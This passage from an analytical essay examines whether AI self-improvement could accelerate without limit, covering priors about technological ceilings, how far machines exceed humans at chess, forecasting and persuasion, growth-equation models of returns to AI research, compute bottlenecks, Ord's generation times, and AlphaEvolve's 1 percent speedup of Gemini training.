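All five people reasoned correctly from the same record. They disagree about the next 1,000 attempts because they started with different priors, the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence. Thorstad says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability. His demand will seem reasonable to someone who starts near the top of the table, but someone who starts at 1 in 2 won't think the claim is extraordinary.

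The calculation also overstates the case for endless improvement, because it compares it with only one alternative. Another possibility is that improvement succeeds 150 times and then reaches a ceiling. That also predicts 100 successes out of 100, so the record can't change the odds between a ceiling at 150 and no ceiling. Only a reason to expect a ceiling at a particular place, or not to expect one, could change those odds. Even certainty that every attempt will succeed would establish only claim A, that people can improve any technology further, because each gain could still be half the size of the last.

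### Readings of history in the dispute about AI

Fisher and Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, think that much of the dispute about AI comes from starting assumptions of this kind. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. In their view, the two camps disagree less about the machines than about how technology has developed in the past. The camps differ on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks.

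In his long argument with Kurzweil, Modis says that Kurzweil's exponential trends are the middle sections of S-curves. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. If so, data from before the curves start to level off can do little to settle the disagreement.

Fisher and Severini also criticize the sceptics' use of S-curves. An S-curve suits internet use, which has an obvious maximum, but fitting one to the whole history of technology assumes the ceiling it is supposed to reveal. The same criticism applies to anyone who fits an exponential and concludes there is no ceiling.

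They go too far, though, in saying that none of these questions has a scientific answer. Farmer and Lafond tested how far ahead one can usefully predict the costs of technologies that are improving, and got a clear answer for horizons of up to about a decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu kept to a similar limit, estimating AI's economic effects for only the next ten years. Forecasts of endless improvement can't be tested this way, because they have no date by which they must come true.

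## How much room there is above human ability

Past growth is weak evidence of where a ceiling is, but claim B, that human ability is not the ceiling for machines, can be tested more directly. One machine that does a task better than any person establishes the claim for that task. Where no such machine exists yet, the argument for the claim depends on what people know about brains and the task.

### Why brains are probably not the limit

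AI Impacts starts from the fact that brains exist, so physics must allow human-level intelligence. But no single brain can do everything that people can do, so this doesn't quite prove that a single machine could. A machine that could do the work of both a surgeon and a tax lawyer, for example, might need more storage than either person's brain. AI Impacts therefore compares machines with the best person at each task. By that standard, a machine that outperforms the average lawyer but not the best one is still below the human level in law.

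AI Impacts knows of no reason to think that human brains are near the limit of what is possible, except at simple tasks such as tic-tac-toe and booking a table. The lack of a known reason is weak evidence on its own. But brains also evolved under constraints that don't apply to machines. Energy was scarce, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal.

A superhuman mind could be possible and still be too hard to build. The water at Niagara Falls moved in one exact pattern over the last ten minutes, so that pattern is possible, but nobody could reproduce it on purpose. AI Impacts sees no similar obstacle to building a superhuman mind. A builder could use any design that worked, rather than having to match one exact pattern.

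### Neurons and processors

AI Impacts also quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's summary of a hardware comparison from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs about 2 billion cycles, roughly ten million times as many. Light carries signals about a million times faster than nerve fibers. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull.

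Speed matters most for work that has to be done in sequence. According to *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about AI, the brain can't rapidly perform any computation that needs more than about 100 steps in a row. In half a second, a neuron that fires 200 times a second completes 100 steps, while a processor completes a billion cycles.

These ratios compare individual parts of brains and computers rather than whole minds. The brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once, and each combines signals from thousands of others, which is much more work than a processor core does in one cycle. AISafety.info, an introductory site about risks from AI, points out that a computer would need a million times the brain's computing power to do the same computation in a millionth of the time. The hardware comparison is therefore good evidence that machines can think faster than people,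 but weaker evidence that they can reach better answers.

### Better, faster or cheaper

Forecasts of world events can become much faster and cheaper even if they become no more accurate. A forecast from superforecasters, the people with the best records at such predictions, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. The company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is about a thousand times faster and thousands of times cheaper.

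Claim B has been true of arithmetic since the first calculators if we measure speed or cost, and by those measures it is now true of many other tasks. Whether it is true of the quality of the result depends on the task.

### Chess and Go

The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses handicaps to measure how far programs have moved ahead since then. At first, the best humans could win again if the machine started one pawn down. Programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns. The post rounds this to three pawns, which it estimates is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. The best human play must be at least that far below perfect play.

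DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in 2016. A year later its successor AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 100 games to none.

The best chess programs may have much less room to improve than human players do. When these programs play each other from the normal starting position, they draw nearly every game, so organizers make them start from positions that favor one side. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, the programs are already close to the best result they can get against a perfect opponent. They could still get better at beating weaker opponents.

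### Weather

Weather forecasts go wrong because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow. Errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones such as storms. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that, as a result, each halving of the initial error extends forecasts by roughly half as much as the one before, which puts a fixed limit on how far ahead they can reach. If the first halving gives forecasters two more days, the next gives one, the next half a day, and so on, all the halvings together give only four days. There would be no fixed limit if every error doubled in two days, however small it was, because each halving would then add two days.

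Hindustan Times puts the limit of weather forecasting at about 15 days. Today's best forecasts are useful for about ten, so even a perfect forecaster could add only about five. People without computers or satellites can forecast perhaps a day or two ahead, so machines have already closed most of the large gap between unaided human ability and the limit. The limit applies to the weather on a particular day, but forecasters can sometimes tell months ahead that a season will probably be warmer or wetter than usual.

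### Mathematics

Tests are a poor way to measure how far machines could go beyond people in mathematics. In most years, a few students get the maximum score of 42 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. No machine can beat that score, however good it is at mathematics. If one system solves 49 of a test's 50 problems and a later system solves all 50, the later one could be slightly better or enormously better. A system that scores near 100 percent may still be far below the limit of mathematical ability.

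Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty. By AI Impacts' standard, OpenAI's 2026 results on matrix multiplication are beyond the human level because they went further than anyone had before, but this is only one problem. AI companies also have more reason to announce their systems' successes than their failures, so a list of successes doesn't show how often machines do better than mathematicians.

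The best known exponent for matrix multiplication may now be as low as possible, but mathematics will always have more theorems to prove. People may not care about those theorems, though.

### Are people already near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that few real-world tasks are like chess, in which computers far outperform people. They think that in many tasks chance causes errors that skill cannot remove, and that people already make few others. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

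A reader commenting on the newsletter AI Snake Oil gives another reason to expect this. People have goals of their own, and when someone tries to thwart those goals, they work out what is happening and adapt. This makes people harder for anyone to predict or persuade, which suggests a low ceiling on both abilities but doesn't show that humans have reached it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the essay, says the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been proven wrong or soon will be.

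### Forecasting and chance

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose the favorite in every match has a 70 percent chance of winning. The best possible forecast is then 70 percent each time. The squared difference between forecast and outcome is 0.09 when the favorite wins and 0.49 when it loses, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. No forecaster could expect a lower average without information that changed the odds.

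The figures in Astral Codex Ten imply that prediction markets, where people bet on events, scored about 0.21 on American football in a 2010 study. Professional forecasters on the website Metaculus score about 0.12, mostly on geopolitical questions. Their lower (better) score doesn't mean that they are more skilled, because sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, while many geopolitical questions have a fairly obvious answer.

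A score of 0.12 also doesn't show how close those professionals are to the limit. They would get that score with perfect forecasts if every event had an 86 percent chance of going one way, but they could also get it with imperfect forecasts if the events were more predictable.

### AI forecasters in 2026

In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means a difference too small to distinguish statistically.

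On September 5 an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The cup doesn't meet the terms of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Its human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and they weren't selected teams of trained forecasters. The questions included oil prices and the spread of a virus as well as politics, and none concerned events more than about four months away. Points went to whoever was closest to the truth for longest, which probably favors a program that can update every forecast at any hour. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

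Parity would also be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If people are already near the limit of forecasting ability, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. The prediction fails only if AI keeps pulling ahead. Experts quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

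### How much better could forecasts get?

The earlier Astral Codex Ten post gives rough guesses of forecasting skill on a scale where the average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. It puts professional forecasters at 35 and the best human team, Samotsvety, at 40 to 50. It then estimates the highest score an AI could reach by assuming that AI's final lead over the best humans will be as large as some earlier advance.

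| Size of AI's final lead over the best humans | Highest score | Forecast for an event that will happen, if the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets' lead over simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's lead over professional forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs' lead over human champions | 85 | 62% |

In the last estimate, a three-pawn lead equals three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. If Samotsvety scores 40, that gap is 5 points and the limit is 55. If it scores 50, the gap is 15 and the limit is 95. The chess comparison is therefore consistent with almost any limit.

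The last column shows that even the highest of these estimates corresponds to moving a forecast only from 50 to 62 percent on average, so AI could score far better than people and its forecasts could still be uncertain for most events. The author nevertheless puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70 percent.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the policy again. The table shows how much further agreement moved than after a chat about an unrelated topic.

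| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters in these experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

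The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and his co-authors held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

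Greater speed led to a better result here, unlike in checkers, but the gain was modest. Making three times as many claims went with about 4 more points of persuasion. If that pattern continued, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Among people contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

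These experiments test part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The persuaders were trained, and the AI clearly outperformed them. But the debaters argued alone, without automated tools during the conversation, and changing your mind about a policy is different from acting against your own interests.

A further experiment came closer to testing the prediction about self-interest. It gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But giving part of a pound to a well-known charity is very different from handing your savings to a swindler, so the prediction is still largely untested. The broader idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion looks wrong for text conversations about policy, where their typing speed seems to have held them back.

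### How far AI software could improve

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden try to estimate how much more efficient AI software could become, meaning how much less computing power it could need to reach a given level of performance. They conclude that efficiency could rise by many factors of ten before reaching its limits. They use the human brain as a reference point and allow for further gains beyond it.

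Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are probably enough to match what a brain does. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so at that rate, learning everything a 30-year-old knows would take roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The largest AI training runs have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>, over a hundred times as many.

The size of that gap is uncertain, because Carlsmith considered anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second plausible. The low figure makes the gap at least 10,000-fold, and the high figure could remove it. The comparison is also imperfect, because AI models learn about far more subjects than any person does, but a person starts life with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

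The room beyond the brain is harder to estimate. Davidson's estimate rests on informed guesses, unlike Carnot's limit, which follows from a law of physics. He says he interviewed people about how software could become more efficient than the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the results. One reviewer pointed out that there could be further fundamental improvements, so he allowed for those too, to avoid biasing the estimate downward. He calls the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and accepts that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulations assume.

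Even a good estimate of efficiency would not show how much better the results could be. If software became a thousand times more efficient, the same data center could run a thousand times as many AI forecasters. They could answer far more questions about elections and oil prices, but they still couldn't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now.

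## Whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down

More efficient AI software would let a company run more AI researchers on the computers it already has and put them to work improving the software further. Each round would bring more researchers but also harder problems. Charles Jones's growth equation covers both effects, so economists have adapted it to work out which is stronger.

### The condition for acceleration

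The equation is

dA/dt = d L<sup>a</sup> A<sup>1−b</sup>

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, a allows for duplicated effort and b measures how much harder ideas become to find. Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on it. If C is the computing power that runs them, the number of AI researchers is proportional to C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many. Replacing L with CA gives

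dA/dt = d C<sup>a</sup> A<sup>1+a−b</sup>

Computing power stays fixed in this scenario, so only efficiency (A) changes. Each time it doubles, the number of researchers doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>a</sup>. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2<sup>b</sup>. Progress therefore speeds up if a is greater than b and slows down if a is less than b. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

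Researchers usually state this condition in terms of the returns to research, r = a/b, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. Suppose r is exactly 1 and no effort is duplicated. Doubling cumulative research effort then doubles efficiency, which doubles the number of AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much research, which twice as many researchers finish in the same time.

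If a is 1, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply returns of about 0.3 for the American economy, 0.14 for corn seeds and 5 for chips. With a return of 0.14, corn seeds would improve more and more slowly even if each improvement in the seeds also sped up plant breeding.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + a − b. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when a exceeds b, but their values differ. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

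### Two cases

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before if a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, and about 7 percent more if a = 0.5 and b = 0.6. The table compares these cases with steady exponential growth.

| Gain in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1,000 times | 45 months | 60 months | 84 months |
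| 1 million times | 67 months | 120 months | 251 months |
| 1 billion times | 78 months | 180 months | 585 months |
| Infinite | 90 months | Never | Never |

The cases differ greatly only in the long run. Efficiency rises a thousandfold within seven years even when progress keeps slowing down. A human research team of constant size, with the same starting speed and the same b of 0.6, would need about 61 years for that gain. So evidence that r is below 1 would count against acceleration, but not against a very large improvement.

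Jones's equation puts no upper limit on efficiency. Even in the slowing case, efficiency grows roughly as the tenth power of time, so it eventually passes any finite level.

Ord calls this process a "labour explosion" because these gains increase the number of AI researchers, not their intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and would presumably do some of both.

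### Estimates of the returns

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have been growing steadily for a long time, but otherwise the estimate can be far off. For example, a team of constant size that makes any progress at all appears to have infinite returns, because its effort has not grown.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho made an early attempt to do better in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data are for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They used its rising Elo ratings from 2013 to 2024 to estimate how much less computing each version needed to play as well as an older one. They measured research effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day.

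Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the simple method gives returns of 2.4. Erdil and his co-authors then fitted a statistical model to the whole history, including a jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. The model gave returns of 0.83, with a 95 percent range of about 0.53 to 1.12. The same record therefore suggests rapid acceleration under the simple method but a probable slowdown under the statistical model.

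For four other kinds of software, they had little data beyond an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject, and combined the two figures with deliberately vague starting assumptions.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
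| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solving logic puzzles known as SAT problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT problems is entirely above 1. Erdil and colleagues warn that the results depend on how they measured research effort, and that they had too little data to check whether the equation fits.

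In the figures that Bloom and colleagues used for the American economy, the number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose so smoothly that it is nearly impossible to estimate a and b separately. For that purpose, the 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and his co-authors couldn't rule out, at the usual standard of statistical significance, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. If it had none, a would be zero, and adding AI researchers would achieve nothing. They did find evidence of an effect for Stockfish, though they call that evidence weaker than they would like.

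Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast the number of researchers grew in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. If so, the first AI systems able to do all AI research could produce far better ones within months, even without more computing power.

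*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates. It gives Eth and Davidson's range as 1 to 4, and lists an estimate of 1.2 for Davidson's later paper with Tom Houlden, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Their range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

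These estimates agree partly because they rely on much of the same data. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, both of Davidson's papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests take computing power. Suppose every idea needs an experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week. A company with ten thousand spare chips can test ten ideas a week, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. More researchers would help only if they could choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones.

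Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each value would mean for research that uses labor and a fixed amount of computing power:

- Above 1, enough labor can make up for limited computing power. The condition for acceleration is still that a exceeds b.
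- At exactly 1, additional labor helps less. If computing power has a weight of one third in research, two thirds of a has to exceed b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, two thirds of a is only 0.4, so progress slows down instead of speeding up.
- Below 1, limited computing power puts a ceiling on research effort. Progress can then keep accelerating only if b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

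They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are good substitutes. Computing per employee rose by about 2.6 percent with each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing, which gives an elasticity of 2.58.

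Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that counts experiments instead of computing power. As AI models grow, an experiment close to the size of the largest model needs more computing. In this version the elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot substitute for large experiments at all.

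The data can't settle which version is right. AI companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research always used a third as much computing as training. In the second version, as they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so that estimate could be badly wrong. The first version's result also depends on how they calculated the price of computing. With another method, the elasticity fell to 0.89, slightly below 1.

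Eth and Davidson think researchers could get around this bottleneck, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper. Whitfill and Wu answer in effect that better algorithms also raise the standard the tests must meet. If an algorithm makes both a full-sized model and its test versions twice as effective, the company can still run only the same number of full-sized tests.

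Much therefore depends on how far researchers can trust small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage like this speeds up research only once. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones.

### More researchers or better ones

Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli, who works at the research organization GovAI, points out that this implies a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, so his model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of a given amount of computing on the research tasks it can already do. Capability is the share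 of research tasks it can do at all.

In this model, progress accelerates indefinitely only if AI becomes more efficient and learns new tasks, both fast enough. Suppose AI can do nine of the ten tasks in a research project. If it becomes more efficient but never learns the tenth, the people who do that task eventually limit how fast the project can go, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If it learns the tenth task but doesn't become more efficient, the same computers have to cover ten tasks instead of nine, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

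Tadepalli calculates returns for each kind of progress, and both have to be above 1. AI software doubles in efficiency about every 9.0 months on his central estimate, while the staff of leading AI companies doubles about every 9.7 months. Dividing 9.7 by 9.0 gives returns of about 1.07 for efficiency.

To calculate returns for capability, Tadepalli starts with estimates by METR, an evaluation group, of the longest tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in that length to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then estimates that each doubling of the length lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that still needed people. After allowing for how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back the rest, he gets returns of 3.45.

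The 60 percent figure depends on the lengths of only 15 tasks, the ones in METR's collection that took people more than four hours. Including every task that took more than an hour lowers the figure to about 30 percent.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the six inputs to his calculation:

| | Central estimate | 95 percent range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
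| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The median for capability in the simulations is 2.01, well below the central estimate, because much of the range Tadepalli allows for the inputs is less favorable than his central values. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on assumptions he chose to span the published evidence, which is too poor to support a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is probably what would hold an explosion back. Its returns are lower than those of capability in 80 percent of the simulations.

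His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it leaves Whitfill and Wu's question open. It also assumes that people always keep some share of the research tasks, however small, so it can't show what would happen if AI did all of them. If an AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count it only as more efficient, although other forecasters expect that skill to matter a great deal.

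### The most useful measurement

In Tadepalli's simulations, whether an explosion occurs depends mainly on how fast AI software is becoming more efficient. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, while one occurs in 85 percent of the fifth where it improves fastest. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs would together remove 24 percent.

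His central figure is a weighted average of four estimates. The last column of the table shows the efficiency returns implied by each estimate alone.

| What researchers measured | Doubling time | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed test score, adjusted for better hardware | 7 months | 1/2 | 1.4 |
| Computing needed to train language models | 8.4 months | 1/6 | 1.2 |
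| Computing needed for image recognition | 9 months | 1/6 | 1.1 |
| Gains in training language models that do not depend on their size | 8 years | 1/6 | 0.1 |

The last estimate comes from researchers who retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 came from innovations that helped models of all sizes equally. The rest came from innovations that helped large models more than small ones. Some past progress may therefore have depended on companies building ever larger models, and future progress could slow if computing power stopped growing.

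Tadepalli gives the most weight to the cost of running models, because it determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. But the estimate of that cost is based on a few open models over about a year and a half. Better figures for the most advanced models would help most.

Estimating r requires figures for the growth of research effort as well as for efficiency. The staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector has grown by only 23 percent a year. Using the sector's growth instead raises the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. Counting the computing power for experiments as part of research effort lowers them to about 0.8. Estimating r also requires knowing how much progress changes when research effort changes, which is hard to learn from past trends. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials on a related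 question, how far researchers can replace computing power.

Fast progress doesn't by itself show that progress is accelerating. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares self-improvement to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. This number is the boost that a small improvement gives to later research, divided by the increase in difficulty. In the simple growth equation it equals a/b, the same as r. Hiring more people or buying more computers can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a company could improve its systems quickly with a number below 1, or slowly with one above 1.

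Measurements at one company could also miss acceleration across the industry. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

### Growth that never reaches infinity

In the accelerating case above, the equation's solution reaches infinity after 90 months. Ord shows that this result depends on treating self-improvement as continuous, when an AI system needs time to design, train and test its successor. He calls this period the generation time.

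Suppose a machine's level starts at 2 and the gain per year equals the square of the level. If improvement were continuous, the level would reach infinity after six months. But if each successor takes a full year to build, the level goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is faster than any exponential, yet the level is finite at every date because only a finite number of successors have been built by then.

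Even continuous growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. A level that squares every year, for example, goes from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100 million. This happens if the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the level, perhaps because each AI researcher learns a little more from the others as their number grows. Kurzweil found this pattern more plausible than one that reaches infinity. In continuous models it falls in a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth, but Ord finds that it becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

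To reach infinite capability by a finite date, a machine has to complete infinitely many rounds of self-improvement before then. It can do so if each round takes half as long as the one before, as in the example of hyperbolic growth that Chalmers quotes. Even a constant gain of one point per round would then take it past every finite level by that date.

If the rounds take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by the round number), their length also shrinks toward zero. But these times form a harmonic series, which has no finite total, so the machine completes only finitely many rounds by any date. Ord proves that a model of this kind reaches infinity if and only if the round times add up to a finite total and the gains do not.

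He thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing the next generation of chip-making machines can take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system might rewrite the software that manages its work in seconds, but such changes would probably soon stop helping if the underlying model stayed the same.

Burtsev also finds that the length of the development cycle limits acceleration. In his model, however fast research goes, an extra improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, that is at most 44 percent growth a year.

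### How the acceleration would end

In the accelerating case, a minimum generation time would keep efficiency from becoming infinite. Suppose each round doubles efficiency and no round can take less than a month. The rounds get shorter until they reach that minimum after 26 doublings, about 75 months from the start. Efficiency then doubles every month, which is extremely fast but only exponential growth. By month 90, when efficiency becomes infinite in the original model, it has doubled about 40 times. That is roughly a trillionfold gain, so a ceiling on efficiency might well have stopped growth earlier.

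Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through stages like these:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth is exponential again, but much faster than at the start.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth flattens out as in an S-curve.

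The third stage depends on each round still improving AI by a constant proportion. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth would become linear once generation times stopped falling.

Progress in the last stage could level off below the greatest possible intelligence. Ord points out that it could stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or because of some weakness in the AI that began the process. Two intelligence explosions starting from different systems could therefore end at different levels. In Burtsev's model, too, acceleration ends before a system reaches the limit of its basic approach, because further improvements become so difficult that the reproduction number falls below 1. A new approach could raise the limit and start the process again.

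A measure can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on some type of task, the average time between its mistakes on that type of task becomes infinite, just as the number of addresses read per error does when there are no errors. The system might still be poor at other tasks.

Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later. Growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent in three successive months would mean progress was accelerating, but if the pattern continued, the level would still be finite at every date. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how quickly rounds of self-improvement are getting shorter, but not how short they can become.

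Self-improvement could also matter a great deal without accelerating in this way. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did at the old pace.

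## What AI has so far done for AI research

AI systems now do much of the routine work of AI research, and one has slightly sped up the training of the model it runs on. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build these systems. They decide what to measure and publish, and outsiders can check very little of it.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and error (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a starting program and a test that automatically scores any version of it. Google's Gemini language models suggest changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, then includes some of the better ones in the models' next prompt.

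One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was part of the software that trains Gemini. To multiply large matrices, the software divides them into smaller blocks. The best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and the design of the chip, and engineers could spend months working out rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve took days to find a rule that made the multiplication 23 percent faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

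These figures imply that the routine had taken up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1 percent.

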